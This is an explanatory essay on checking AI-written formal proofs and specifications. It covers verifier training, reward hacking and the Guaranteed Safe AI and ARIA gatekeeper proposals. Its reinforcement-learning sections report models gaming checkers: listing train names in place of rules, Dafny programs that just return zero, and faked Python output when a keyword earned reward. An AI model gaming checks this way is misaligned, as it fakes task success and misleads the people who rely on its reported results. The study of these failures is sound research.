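Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. After researchers corrected 20 theorems that had been impossible to prove, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved three of them and another model, Kimina-Prover, proved two. But when the researchers tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, in which some theorems had been too easy, the scores fell. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are right.

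A single kernel bug can make every statement provable, while a wrong statement affects only the results that depend on it, so the two kinds of fault can't be measured on one scale. In ordinary use, though, wrong statements are much more common. The audit certified hundreds of faults in statements and reported three proofs that got through because of a software bug. The notes on the kernel bugs don't mention any honest proof that turned out to be wrong. Program specifications have the same weakness as theorems, and even some of the trusted contracts in VerusEval left out requirements. A second kernel can't catch a wrong statement or specification, since both kernels would check the proof against it.

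## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a checker?

A checker's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are also used to train the model, because training makes the model more likely to repeat wrong answers that pass. In an evaluation, the same mistakes only make the model's score wrong. The harm from training depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger mistakes than on how many mistakes the checker makes.

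### How the training works

The usual name for this method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward *r*, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares the rewards within the group. In a common version, each answer gets an *advantage* *A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation.
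4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If one of the two passing answers is wrong, it still gets the same advantage as the right one. If wrong answers of that type are easier to write than right ones, they will turn up more often in later groups and earn more rewards. This is *reward hacking*, getting the checker's approval without doing the intended task, and it can happen without the model knowing how the checker works or intending to cheat.

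When all eight answers in a group pass the checker, each one's reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if all eight are wrong.

### Lists instead of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that explains the difference. In the simplest case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the answer gives the correct direction for each train in the task, so "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" also passes, although it isn't a rule and doesn't apply to any other train.

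To expose such answers, the researchers retested every answer on a copy of the task with new names. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the cars and their colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original task but fails the renamed one.

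On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut 368 times and GPT-5 took it 4 times. GPT-5 Mini took it 83 times at its highest reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and never at low effort. Most of the shortcuts came on the harder tasks. Some were disguised. For example, one GPT-5 answer had the form of a general rule, but its condition listed individual cars by name.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models never took the shortcut, which Helff and colleagues attribute to the models' lack of training on verifiable rewards. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to make an assumption. Two models from the open Olmo 3 family were trained on verifiable rewards and didn't take the shortcut either. About half of the Ministral models' answers weren't grammatical rules, so those answers couldn't have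 passed either test.

A controlled experiment is more convincing because its two training runs differed only in the reward. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the usual check then kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment included only one run with each reward, on one type of task.

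The renamed check stops models from listing trains by name, but it wouldn't stop them from listing trains by description, as in "a train with a short red car, or one with two long blue cars", because renaming the trains doesn't change their descriptions. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such answers.

### Returning zero

A verifier can reward the same sort of behaviour even when it makes no mistake. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for problems that each came with a specification. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the specification or switched off verification. During training, the average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

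Tan then examined the model's answers to five of these problems. One specification, for a problem called Cowbell Packing, required only `result >= 0`, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`. Another problem was to calculate the remaining area of a farm. Its specification already defined a function for this, and the model's program only called that function. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from answers like these.

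The first program is wrong. The second returns the right area, so a user would have no reason to complain. But the specification already contained a solution, so rewarding the second program doesn't teach the model to work one out.

Dafny correctly accepted the constant program, since zero isn't negative. The specification was too weak, whereas the kernel bugs in the previous section were faults in the checker itself. Every correct verifier will accept the constant program until someone strengthens the specification. The shortcut in the train tasks also comes from an incomplete requirement. The checker compared the directions correctly, but its test didn't require the answer to be general.

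Tan tried to fix this by filtering the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the task and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. Of 2,334 problems, 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. In training on the filtered problems, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A version that let the model read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts did better, raising the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. Some of these programs may still pass only because their specifications are weak, since a language model did the filtering and Tan deliberately allowed specifications to give away some of the solution.

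### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

When the model writes the specification itself, it can make verification trivial. SpecRL, the training method that Huang and colleagues developed, therefore gives half of the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. The model receives a finished Dafny program and adds a specification and proof hints. Its reward is the sum of four parts, each available only if the earlier ones succeeded:

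- 0.05 if the answer contains a readable Dafny file,
- 0.15 if the file compiles,
- 0.30 if Dafny verifies it,
- 0.50 multiplied by the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

To make the wrong outputs, a language model suggests inputs, the system runs the program on them, and the model then changes the results. For the earlier function that returns the largest number in an array, three wrong outputs for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] are 3, 14 and 100. A fourth is 99 for the empty array, where the program returns −1. The faulty specification from the first section covers only non-empty arrays and requires a result at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so it earns 0.625. A version that also requires the result to be in the array, and no longer excludes the empty array, rejects three of the four and earns 0.875.

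With these four parts alone, a vacuous specification such as `ensures true` would score 0.5, more than the 0.2 that a serious attempt would get if it compiled but couldn't be proved. A model that rarely completes proofs could learn to write vacuous specifications. Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving vacuous specifications a total reward of zero.

They compared SpecRL with training that gave the last 0.50 only if Dafny could prove the new specification at least as strong as a reference. These are the results for 7-billion-parameter models on 232 programs that weren't used in training, with eight attempts at each:

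| Model | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Trained with the reference | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Trained with SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

Huang and colleagues report that SpecRL gains 50% on verification and 26% on rejecting wrong outputs. These are relative gains over the starting model, and each is less than six percentage points. The last column is a useful check because SpecRL's reward doesn't use the reference, but the count there rises only from 15 programs to 21.

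The reference may have helped less because a specification could earn the full reward while still accepting wrong outputs. For one search function, the reference rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. A specification that rejected five was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, so the model had no incentive to improve it.

Experiments with a smaller model show that both halves of SpecRL's reward matter. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, that share rose to 29.4%, but Dafny verified fewer files than before training. No experiment removed only the zero reward for vacuous specifications, so its separate effect is unknown. SpecRL also treats the program's own output as correct, so if the program has a bug, it rewards a specification for describing that bug.

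### When errors average out

Some research suggests that models can learn well from a checker that makes many mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. Reversing the results turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

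(1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

With *p* = 0.2, the average is 0.6*A*, which still points in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalises this using the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the difference is positive, the checker's errors mainly slow learning, but if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

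In the Python experiments, reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point. At 20%, the 95% interval ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. Plesner and colleagues say that their results don't establish a general threshold, although their title is less cautious. They also drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so no wrong program was certain to pass.

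Real checkers often accept the same wrong answer every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with consistent ones by training two small models on decimal arithmetic:

| Checker's error | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower improvement to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement to a similar final level |
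| Accepts answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

A model rewarded for using the word "Certainly" starts its answer with it and mostly still does the calculation, but a model rewarded for using "python" writes Python-like code, doesn't run it, and makes up the result. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, the second model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

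The error rate before training doesn't predict this collapse. If few of the model's answers contain the word "python" at first, the checker rarely makes a mistake. The error rate then rises as the model learns to use the word. The formula for random errors doesn't apply here because it assumes a constant error rate.

### A leaky test suite

These consistent errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors in a real set of tests. Zhang trained models on 250 Python problems, and the reward came from either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred extra ones. Zhang fixed the main analysis and its pass mark before the training runs. After 400 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems than one trained with the original tests. The data made a gap above 0.75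 points unlikely.

The original tests rewarded some incorrect programs. On the problems where those tests were known to be weak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. In a review of all the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, about half were definitely wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests.

However, training doesn't seem to have made these wrong programs more common. Their share of the rewarded answers stayed steady, and the untrained model already made the same sorts of error. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. The result is reassuring only for short training runs, because both versions of the main model improved by less than three points on new problems, so the weak tests had little improvement to reduce.

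### Damage measured exactly

Zhang could judge correctness only with more tests and a manual review. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score. The model is given a request that an access policy allowed or blocked, and has to say which of the request's ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, explain the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter.

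The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different checkers and measured its true score on new policies. The maximum is 1, and the model started at 0.73. Where there were two runs, the table gives the average:

| Checker used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 |
| Language model as judge | 0.87 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing from the policy | 0.86 |
| Misreads 5% of the features | 0.82 |
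| Checks only the decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads 15% of the features | 0.66 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.65 |

Suppose a policy blocks guests from making payments. The user's role and the requested tool are enough to explain why it blocked a guest's payment, but so is a list of all ten features. The last checker in the table doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the model learned to add irrelevant features. In one run, the checker's score was 0.94, while the true score was 0.67.

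Training depends mainly on which answers score higher than others in the same group. The checker that looked only at the decision failed because almost every answer had the decision right, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no information. The checker with a missing rule did little harm because it still ranked most explanations in the right order.

With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one leaves about 80% of the explanations with at least one mistake. The damage from these misreadings does not necessarily contradict Plesner and colleagues, because their percentage measures something different.

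Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and settings. Checking only whether the features were enough reduced the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. They couldn't explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. They tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

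Errors from weak specifications resemble the consistent errors in these studies more than the random ones, because a verifier accepts the same wrong program every time. Someone training a model with a verifier can therefore take little reassurance from the tolerance of random errors. Zhang's result is closer to this case, but it involved varied bugs in ordinary attempts at a solution. A program that always returns zero is much easier to learn, and it passes every specification that asks only for a non-negative result.

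### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for a checker's mistakes before a model finds them. *Fuzzing* means running software on many unusual inputs to make it fail. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzes checkers with answers that are wrong in known ways. For example, an answer might mention the right number but conclude with a different one, or a program might print the expected result instead of returning it. The method runs each answer through a lenient checker and a strict one, and records any that only the lenient one accepts.

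Ray deliberately put common bugs into three checkers. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% in structured commands for other software and 56% in short Python programs, while the strict versions accepted none of these wrong answers. Ray chose the bugs, so the percentages don't show how reliable real checkers are. The method is more useful for comparing repairs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers the arithmetic checker accepted from 83% to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero.

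Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was a mistake depends on how strict the format should be. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. But it could read fewer formats, so it might reject correct answers written in formats that this small sample didn't include.

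Ray used simple learning programs rather than a language model. The programs chose among fixed answers, and the faulty arithmetic and command checkers supplied the reward. The programs ended up earning at least 96% of the possible reward with answers that were right only 15% to 18% of the time.

Fuzzing Dafny wouldn't have revealed the problem with Cowbell Packing, because Dafny worked correctly. But a developer could test the specifications in a similar way, by submitting programs that return zero or an empty list and reviewing every specification that accepts one. Zhang takes 16 answers to each problem from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. This count predicted well which problems would reward wrong programs during training. Arunkumar and colleagues measure how often a checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher. They also recommend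 checkers that err towards low scores, because those that gave undeserved high scores did more damage.

Tests before training can miss behaviour that is rare at first, like the use of "python" in the arithmetic experiment. The rewards may not reveal it later either, since an accepted error earns the same reward as a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during this training is generally not enough to identify accepted errors. They independently audit only some answers and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies a similar idea to verified programs, with an audit of the submitted code that can overrule the verifier.

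## Which safety requirements can be written so that a machine can check them?

A better AI model may write better specifications, but only if somebody can say what they should contain. That is easy for some safety requirements, such as that a program never reads outside its memory, which verifiers can already check. To check that a vehicle keeps a safe distance, a verifier also needs a model of cars and drivers, which people have to get right first. Nobody yet knows how to state the requirement "the assistant does not deceive" in a form that a machine could check.

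### Memory, distance and deception

When a program reads item *i* of an array with *n* items, counting from zero, the read stays inside the array if 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. This condition is the same for every program, so nobody has to ask the users what they want. The verifier needs a model of the programming language, including what each instruction does to memory. The people who design the language and its compiler can confirm that model, and anyone can test it on a real computer. Dodds's essay *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025) gives a similar example from Rust, whose compiler guarantees that ordinary programs won't cause memory errors.

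Even this model leaves out the physical properties of the hardware. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have used these properties to break into verified systems. For instance, a proof about a program assumes that reading one row of memory doesn't change another, but on some chips, reading a row over and over can change bits in the next row.

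Now suppose one car follows another at the same speed, *v*. The car behind takes *t* seconds to react and then slows down at a rate *b*, while the car in front slows down at a rate *c*, which is at least as large as *b*. To avoid a collision if the front car brakes, the car behind needs a gap of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*c*).

The minimum safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and both cars braking at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 15 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s², it has to be 34 metres. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the gap has to be 71 metres even if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s².

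A verifier can prove that a car's controller never lets the gap to the vehicle ahead fall below a distance *d*, but it can't prove which value of *d* is safe. To help choose one, engineers can measure braking and reaction times on a test track, and traffic researchers can record how other people drive. Whether *d* should allow for a vehicle ahead that stops instantly is a decision about acceptable risk, probably for a regulator to make. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the gap correctly.

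A ban on deception is much harder to write in a form that a machine can check. On one common definition, an assistant deceives a user if it intentionally makes the user believe something that the assistant believes is false. Checking this would require a model of what the assistant believes, what it intends and what the user will conclude from its words. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to extract beliefs from a system whose workings nobody can read. No profession could currently confirm that such a model was right. People also disagree about whether leaving something out counts as deception.

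A developer could check a simpler requirement, such as that every statement the assistant makes agrees with a trusted database, but a misleading answer can still pass. For example, if a buyer asks whether a used car has been in an accident, the assistant might reply that an inspection last month found no dents. That statement can be true even if the car was in a serious crash and has since been repaired. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute like this may match the real requirement well in normal use but fail once a system optimises for it. The model that returned zero for the Cowbell Packing problem exploited a similar gap.

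### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to give AI systems safety guarantees with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes what happens as a result of the AI's output,
- a *safety specification*, which states which of those outcomes are acceptable,
- a *verifier*, which proves that the output meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

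For the car, the world model describes the brakes, the road and the other drivers. The specification rules out collisions, and the verifier checks either each manoeuvre or the controller that chooses manoeuvres. The AI can remain a black box, because how it came up with a manoeuvre doesn't affect whether the manoeuvre is safe.

The proposal is partly a response to the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is slightly generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing this test. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. The result also holds only while traffic stays the same, and people may drive more aggressively around self-driving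 cars once they are used to them.

A world model also contains assumptions about drivers, but they are explicit. Software in the car can therefore watch for behaviour that violates them and hand control to a simpler backup system, which has its own, less demanding specification.

If the world model may be wrong, the guarantee gets weaker. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for *n* steps. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

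(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

With *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. To reach 99%, *ε* has to be about 0.00001. Somebody has to estimate *ε* to use the formula, and the errors that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of.

People are especially hard to predict, so the paper proposes that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check them all. For example, the driver in front may brake gently, brake hard or not brake at all. This is safer than guessing, but if the set includes stopping dead, the car has to leave a gap of 71 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into it.

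Engineers can write some world models by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers. For anything more complicated, the proposal relies on AI to write the model, and sometimes the specification too. The paper ranks many ways of doing this by how much safety they would provide. These four show how the work could be divided:

| Part | What the AI writes | How people review it |
|---|---|---|
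| World model | Many possible causal models, each with a probability | They check that models from the scientific literature get enough probability |
| World model | One or more causal models | Experts in the field audit all of them |
| Specification | Learned definitions of terms such as "pedestrian", for use in a logical formula | They can read the formula but not the definitions |
| Specification | Small parts that combine into a whole | They audit every part |

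AI could also help with the review by criticising a draft or finding cases where two drafts disagree. For example, another car may cut in and reduce the gap to five metres. Under one draft this is an immediate violation, while under another the car behind has three seconds to fall back. A person who can't read either formula can still say which rule they want.

### From power grids to firewalls

Dalrymple also launched *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research programme based on these ideas, at the UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

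Nine teams received ARIA funding in April 2025 to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the programme's teams is modelling how medicines get from factories to patients. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, which suggests that much of a world model has to come from people who know the field.

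Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for this work went to the tools instead. ARIA then dropped the second phase of work on physical applications, but allowed existing projects to run to their planned end.

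Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that aim to verify widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further funding call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a verified component.

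This work has a good precedent in an earlier US military research programme, where verified software such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The difficulty was that the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change that, but no results from the eight projects seem to be available yet.

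Of the three requirements, the programme now focuses less on distance and more on memory. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to problems with world models, and Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For climate and epidemic models, though, she suggests the aim may have to change from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent. The more ambitious half of the 2024 proposal remains largely untested.

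### How good does a world model have to be?

A valid proof may not hold in the real world if the world model it relies on is wrong. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a popular testing tool, says that a world model only moves the problem, because the AI's developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality instead of convincing them that the AI is safe. He would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

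His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know nearly enough to write that specification, and he jokes that it would take a thousand years of progress. Better physics wouldn't be enough either because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physical laws.

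But a much easier requirement is that a machine provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, suggests building such machines. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, or refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has reviewed it. The verifier then has to check only the software that handles the list or the signature, while the reviewers assess the biology. A dangerous sequence that they fail to recognise will still get through.

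The machine's owner might also tamper with it, so it needs sensors that detect tampering and erase its keys. A buyer or inspector needs a way to check that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open problem for verified systems in general.

The paper also offers three replies to the broader worry that the world is too complicated to model:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one.
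2. An AI that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would itself need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible.
3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them visible.

The third reply is the most convincing. If the car's specification assumes that nobody stops dead on a motorway, a regulator can see this and object. The first reply is right in principle but depends on a good estimate of the uncertainty. The second proves less than it seems to, because a burglar needs to understand only one route into a building, while the person securing it has to understand all of them. An AI's model could also be accurate but in a form that people can't audit.

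Bridges are a more practical precedent. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with imperfect models and safety margins. But bridge design rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that searches millions of designs for the cheapest one that satisfies the rules may find one that exploits a gap in them. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the precedent to AI-written designs.

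### Verifying the network itself

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks are far too large for verifiers. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Treating those parameters as real numbers would simplify the proofs, but computers round their results, so the conclusions might not apply to the actual network. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.

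This is a strong objection to proving things about a language model's weights, but it matters less for the 2024 proposal, where the verifier can check outputs instead. If a car's neural network proposes a manoeuvre, a much smaller program can calculate the gap and reject the manoeuvre if the gap is too small. The objection still applies when there is no simple way to check the output. To find out whether an assistant's answer is deceptive, one would have to know what the assistant believes, and that information, if it exists anywhere, is in the weights.

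For smaller networks that control machines, researchers have a middle way. They look for a function *V* that assigns a number to every state of the system, such that

- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state,
- *V* is greater than 1 in every unsafe state,
- no step that the controller takes increases *V*.

If all three conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. An AI can do the hard work of finding *V*, and a checker only has to confirm the conditions. Ammann wants the programme's tools to support such certificates, including for systems such as power grids. The third condition requires a model of what the controller's actions do, so the certificate can be no more reliable than that model.

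### Systems without a specification

Dodds, who has scoped verification projects for Galois' clients, doubts that most software has a precise specification to verify. In Galois' essay, he imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it produces a verified compiler within a year. This would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because what a compiler should do is clear. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could say exactly what it should do.

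Even the PDF format, which has a published standard and many programs that read it, has been hard to specify formally. Every PDF reader is built to open as many files as possible, so each one repairs faulty files in its own way. Galois spent several years on a formal specification. For most files in a large collection, the researchers couldn't say whether they should count as valid. The finished specification neither described what existing readers do nor settled what they should do.

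Asking the client may not help. When Dodds asks whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, a typical answer is that nobody has thought about it. When he finds that a system breaks its written requirements, he may learn that the violation doesn't matter or that the requirement changed six months ago. He expects people to verify compilers and microkernels quickly if AI makes proofs easy to produce, and then get stuck.

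This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a whole system is correct, but safety requirements can be much narrower. A browser without a complete specification can still be free of memory errors, and a PDF reader can be barred from opening network connections regardless of what counts as a valid PDF. Dodds allows for this when he says that most systems have some core functions that follow a formal specification. His argument applies more strongly to requirements such as "causes no harm", which depend on everything the system does and on who is using it.

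### What the impossibility result rules out

Some people argue that nobody could ever certify an AI system as safe, because a theorem rules it out. They start by supposing that a checker *C* can look at any program and always decide correctly whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as deleting a user's files. They then take any program *P* and build a new program, *Q*, which runs *P* in a sealed environment where *P* can't delete anything. If *P* finishes, *Q* deletes the user's files.

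Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do something forbidden. For any program *P*, we can write a program *Q* that does something forbidden exactly when *P* finishes. Running the checker on *Q* would then tell us whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends the conclusion to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all programs lack.

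The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. A verifier can instead reject anything it can't prove safe, as Dafny does. A developer can also choose a design that is easy to verify, or require the AI to supply a proof with each output. Some safe and useful systems will still fail the check. A checker that rejected everything would never approve an unsafe system, so a verifier's practical value also depends on how many useful systems pass.

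The argument also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. Real computers have a finite number of states, but usually far too many for a checker to search. Limiting how long the system runs is more useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The verifier then only has to consider what can happen within that period.

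Finally, the theorem applies only if someone has defined the forbidden action. Deleting a file is easy to define. Deception is harder, and *C* would need a definition of it before anyone could ask whether *C* can always reach a verdict.

### Who checks the question?

These objections still allow machines to check the answer while people check the question, as in the earlier example of Fermat's Last Theorem. For a safety requirement, the question includes both the specification and the assumptions about the world. Ammann describes the programme as dividing the work this way, and part of its funding goes to tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

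People aren't reliable at writing or reviewing specifications either. Expert reviewers approved the common-elements specification even though an empty list would satisfy it, and Dodds' clients often couldn't say what they wanted. Dalrymple argues in his interview with ARIA that feedback from a proof kernel is much harder for an AI to game than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This holds only if the theorem being proved states the right requirement.

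Reviewers also need some authority to decide requirements that affect the public. The formula for the gap between cars depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the passengers, other drivers and the manufacturer may disagree about that. A proof can show that a car meets the limit, but not that the limit is fair. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says such limits should ideally come from collective deliberation, and Ammann's thesis includes research on how to combine the preferences of different groups.

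The division works best for the software around an AI system. Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit files in one folder and forbids it from opening network connections. Both rules are easy to state and don't depend on what the agent believes or intends. Engineers can confirm that the model of the operating system is accurate, and a verifier can check the program that enforces the rules. The same is true of the software that stores passwords, approves payments or switches the agent off.

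Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written software at many tasks, so people will still use it and have to deal with the remaining risks. A verified sandbox can stop the assistant in the earlier example from sending the buyer's bank details to another computer, but not from persuading the buyer to purchase the damaged car.

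## Do results on games and exercises carry over to safety-relevant work?

Most measurements of AI-written formal artefacts come from games and short exercises, whereas a verified sandbox would be working software with real users. The method of checking carries over well to such software, although it takes much more work to apply, but the measured success rate does not carry over. The model's skill carries over in part, but the evidence is thin, and very little of it concerns safety-critical requirements.

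### Eleven real systems

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, asked language models to write TLA+ models of eleven pieces of software, ranging from a lock in an operating system to the part of a distributed database that keeps its servers in agreement. The source code runs from 175 to 5,360 lines. Nobody had to write a reference model, because the software itself serves as the reference. Each TLA+ model goes through four checks:

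1. **Syntax.** A parser checks that the file is grammatical.
2. **Runtime.** The model checker TLC explores the model. The score is the share of the model's actions that run without an error.
3. **Conformance.** The researchers add logging to the real software, record what it does, and check whether the model can take the same steps. The score is the share of logged actions that match.
4. **Invariants.** TLC tests properties that the system should have, such as that only one process holds the lock at a time. The score is the share that hold.

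Like transition accuracy for games, the conformance check replays recorded steps of a trusted program in the AI's version. So the method carries over, but adding a new system takes effort, most of which goes into the logging. Adding the database Etcd to the benchmark took one of the researchers four days.

The scores differ greatly between small and large systems. The table compares a spinlock, a simple lock with 213 lines of code, with Etcd's 2,159-line version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Each row gives the best of five attempts, in percent:

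| System and language model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spinlock, GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Etcd Raft, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 25 | 8 | 69 |
| Etcd Raft, GPT-5 | 48 | – | – | – |

The language models also did poorly on three systems with compiler-generated code, one of which has only 175 lines, so length isn't the only difficulty.

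A TLA+ model that does very little breaks few rules, which may explain how one can match the software on 8% of its actions and still satisfy 69% of the required properties. The results across all the systems fit this explanation. The TLA+ models violated only 8.3% of the *safety* properties, which in this field state that something bad never happens, but 41.9% of the *liveness* properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to weak reasoning about time, which may also play a part.

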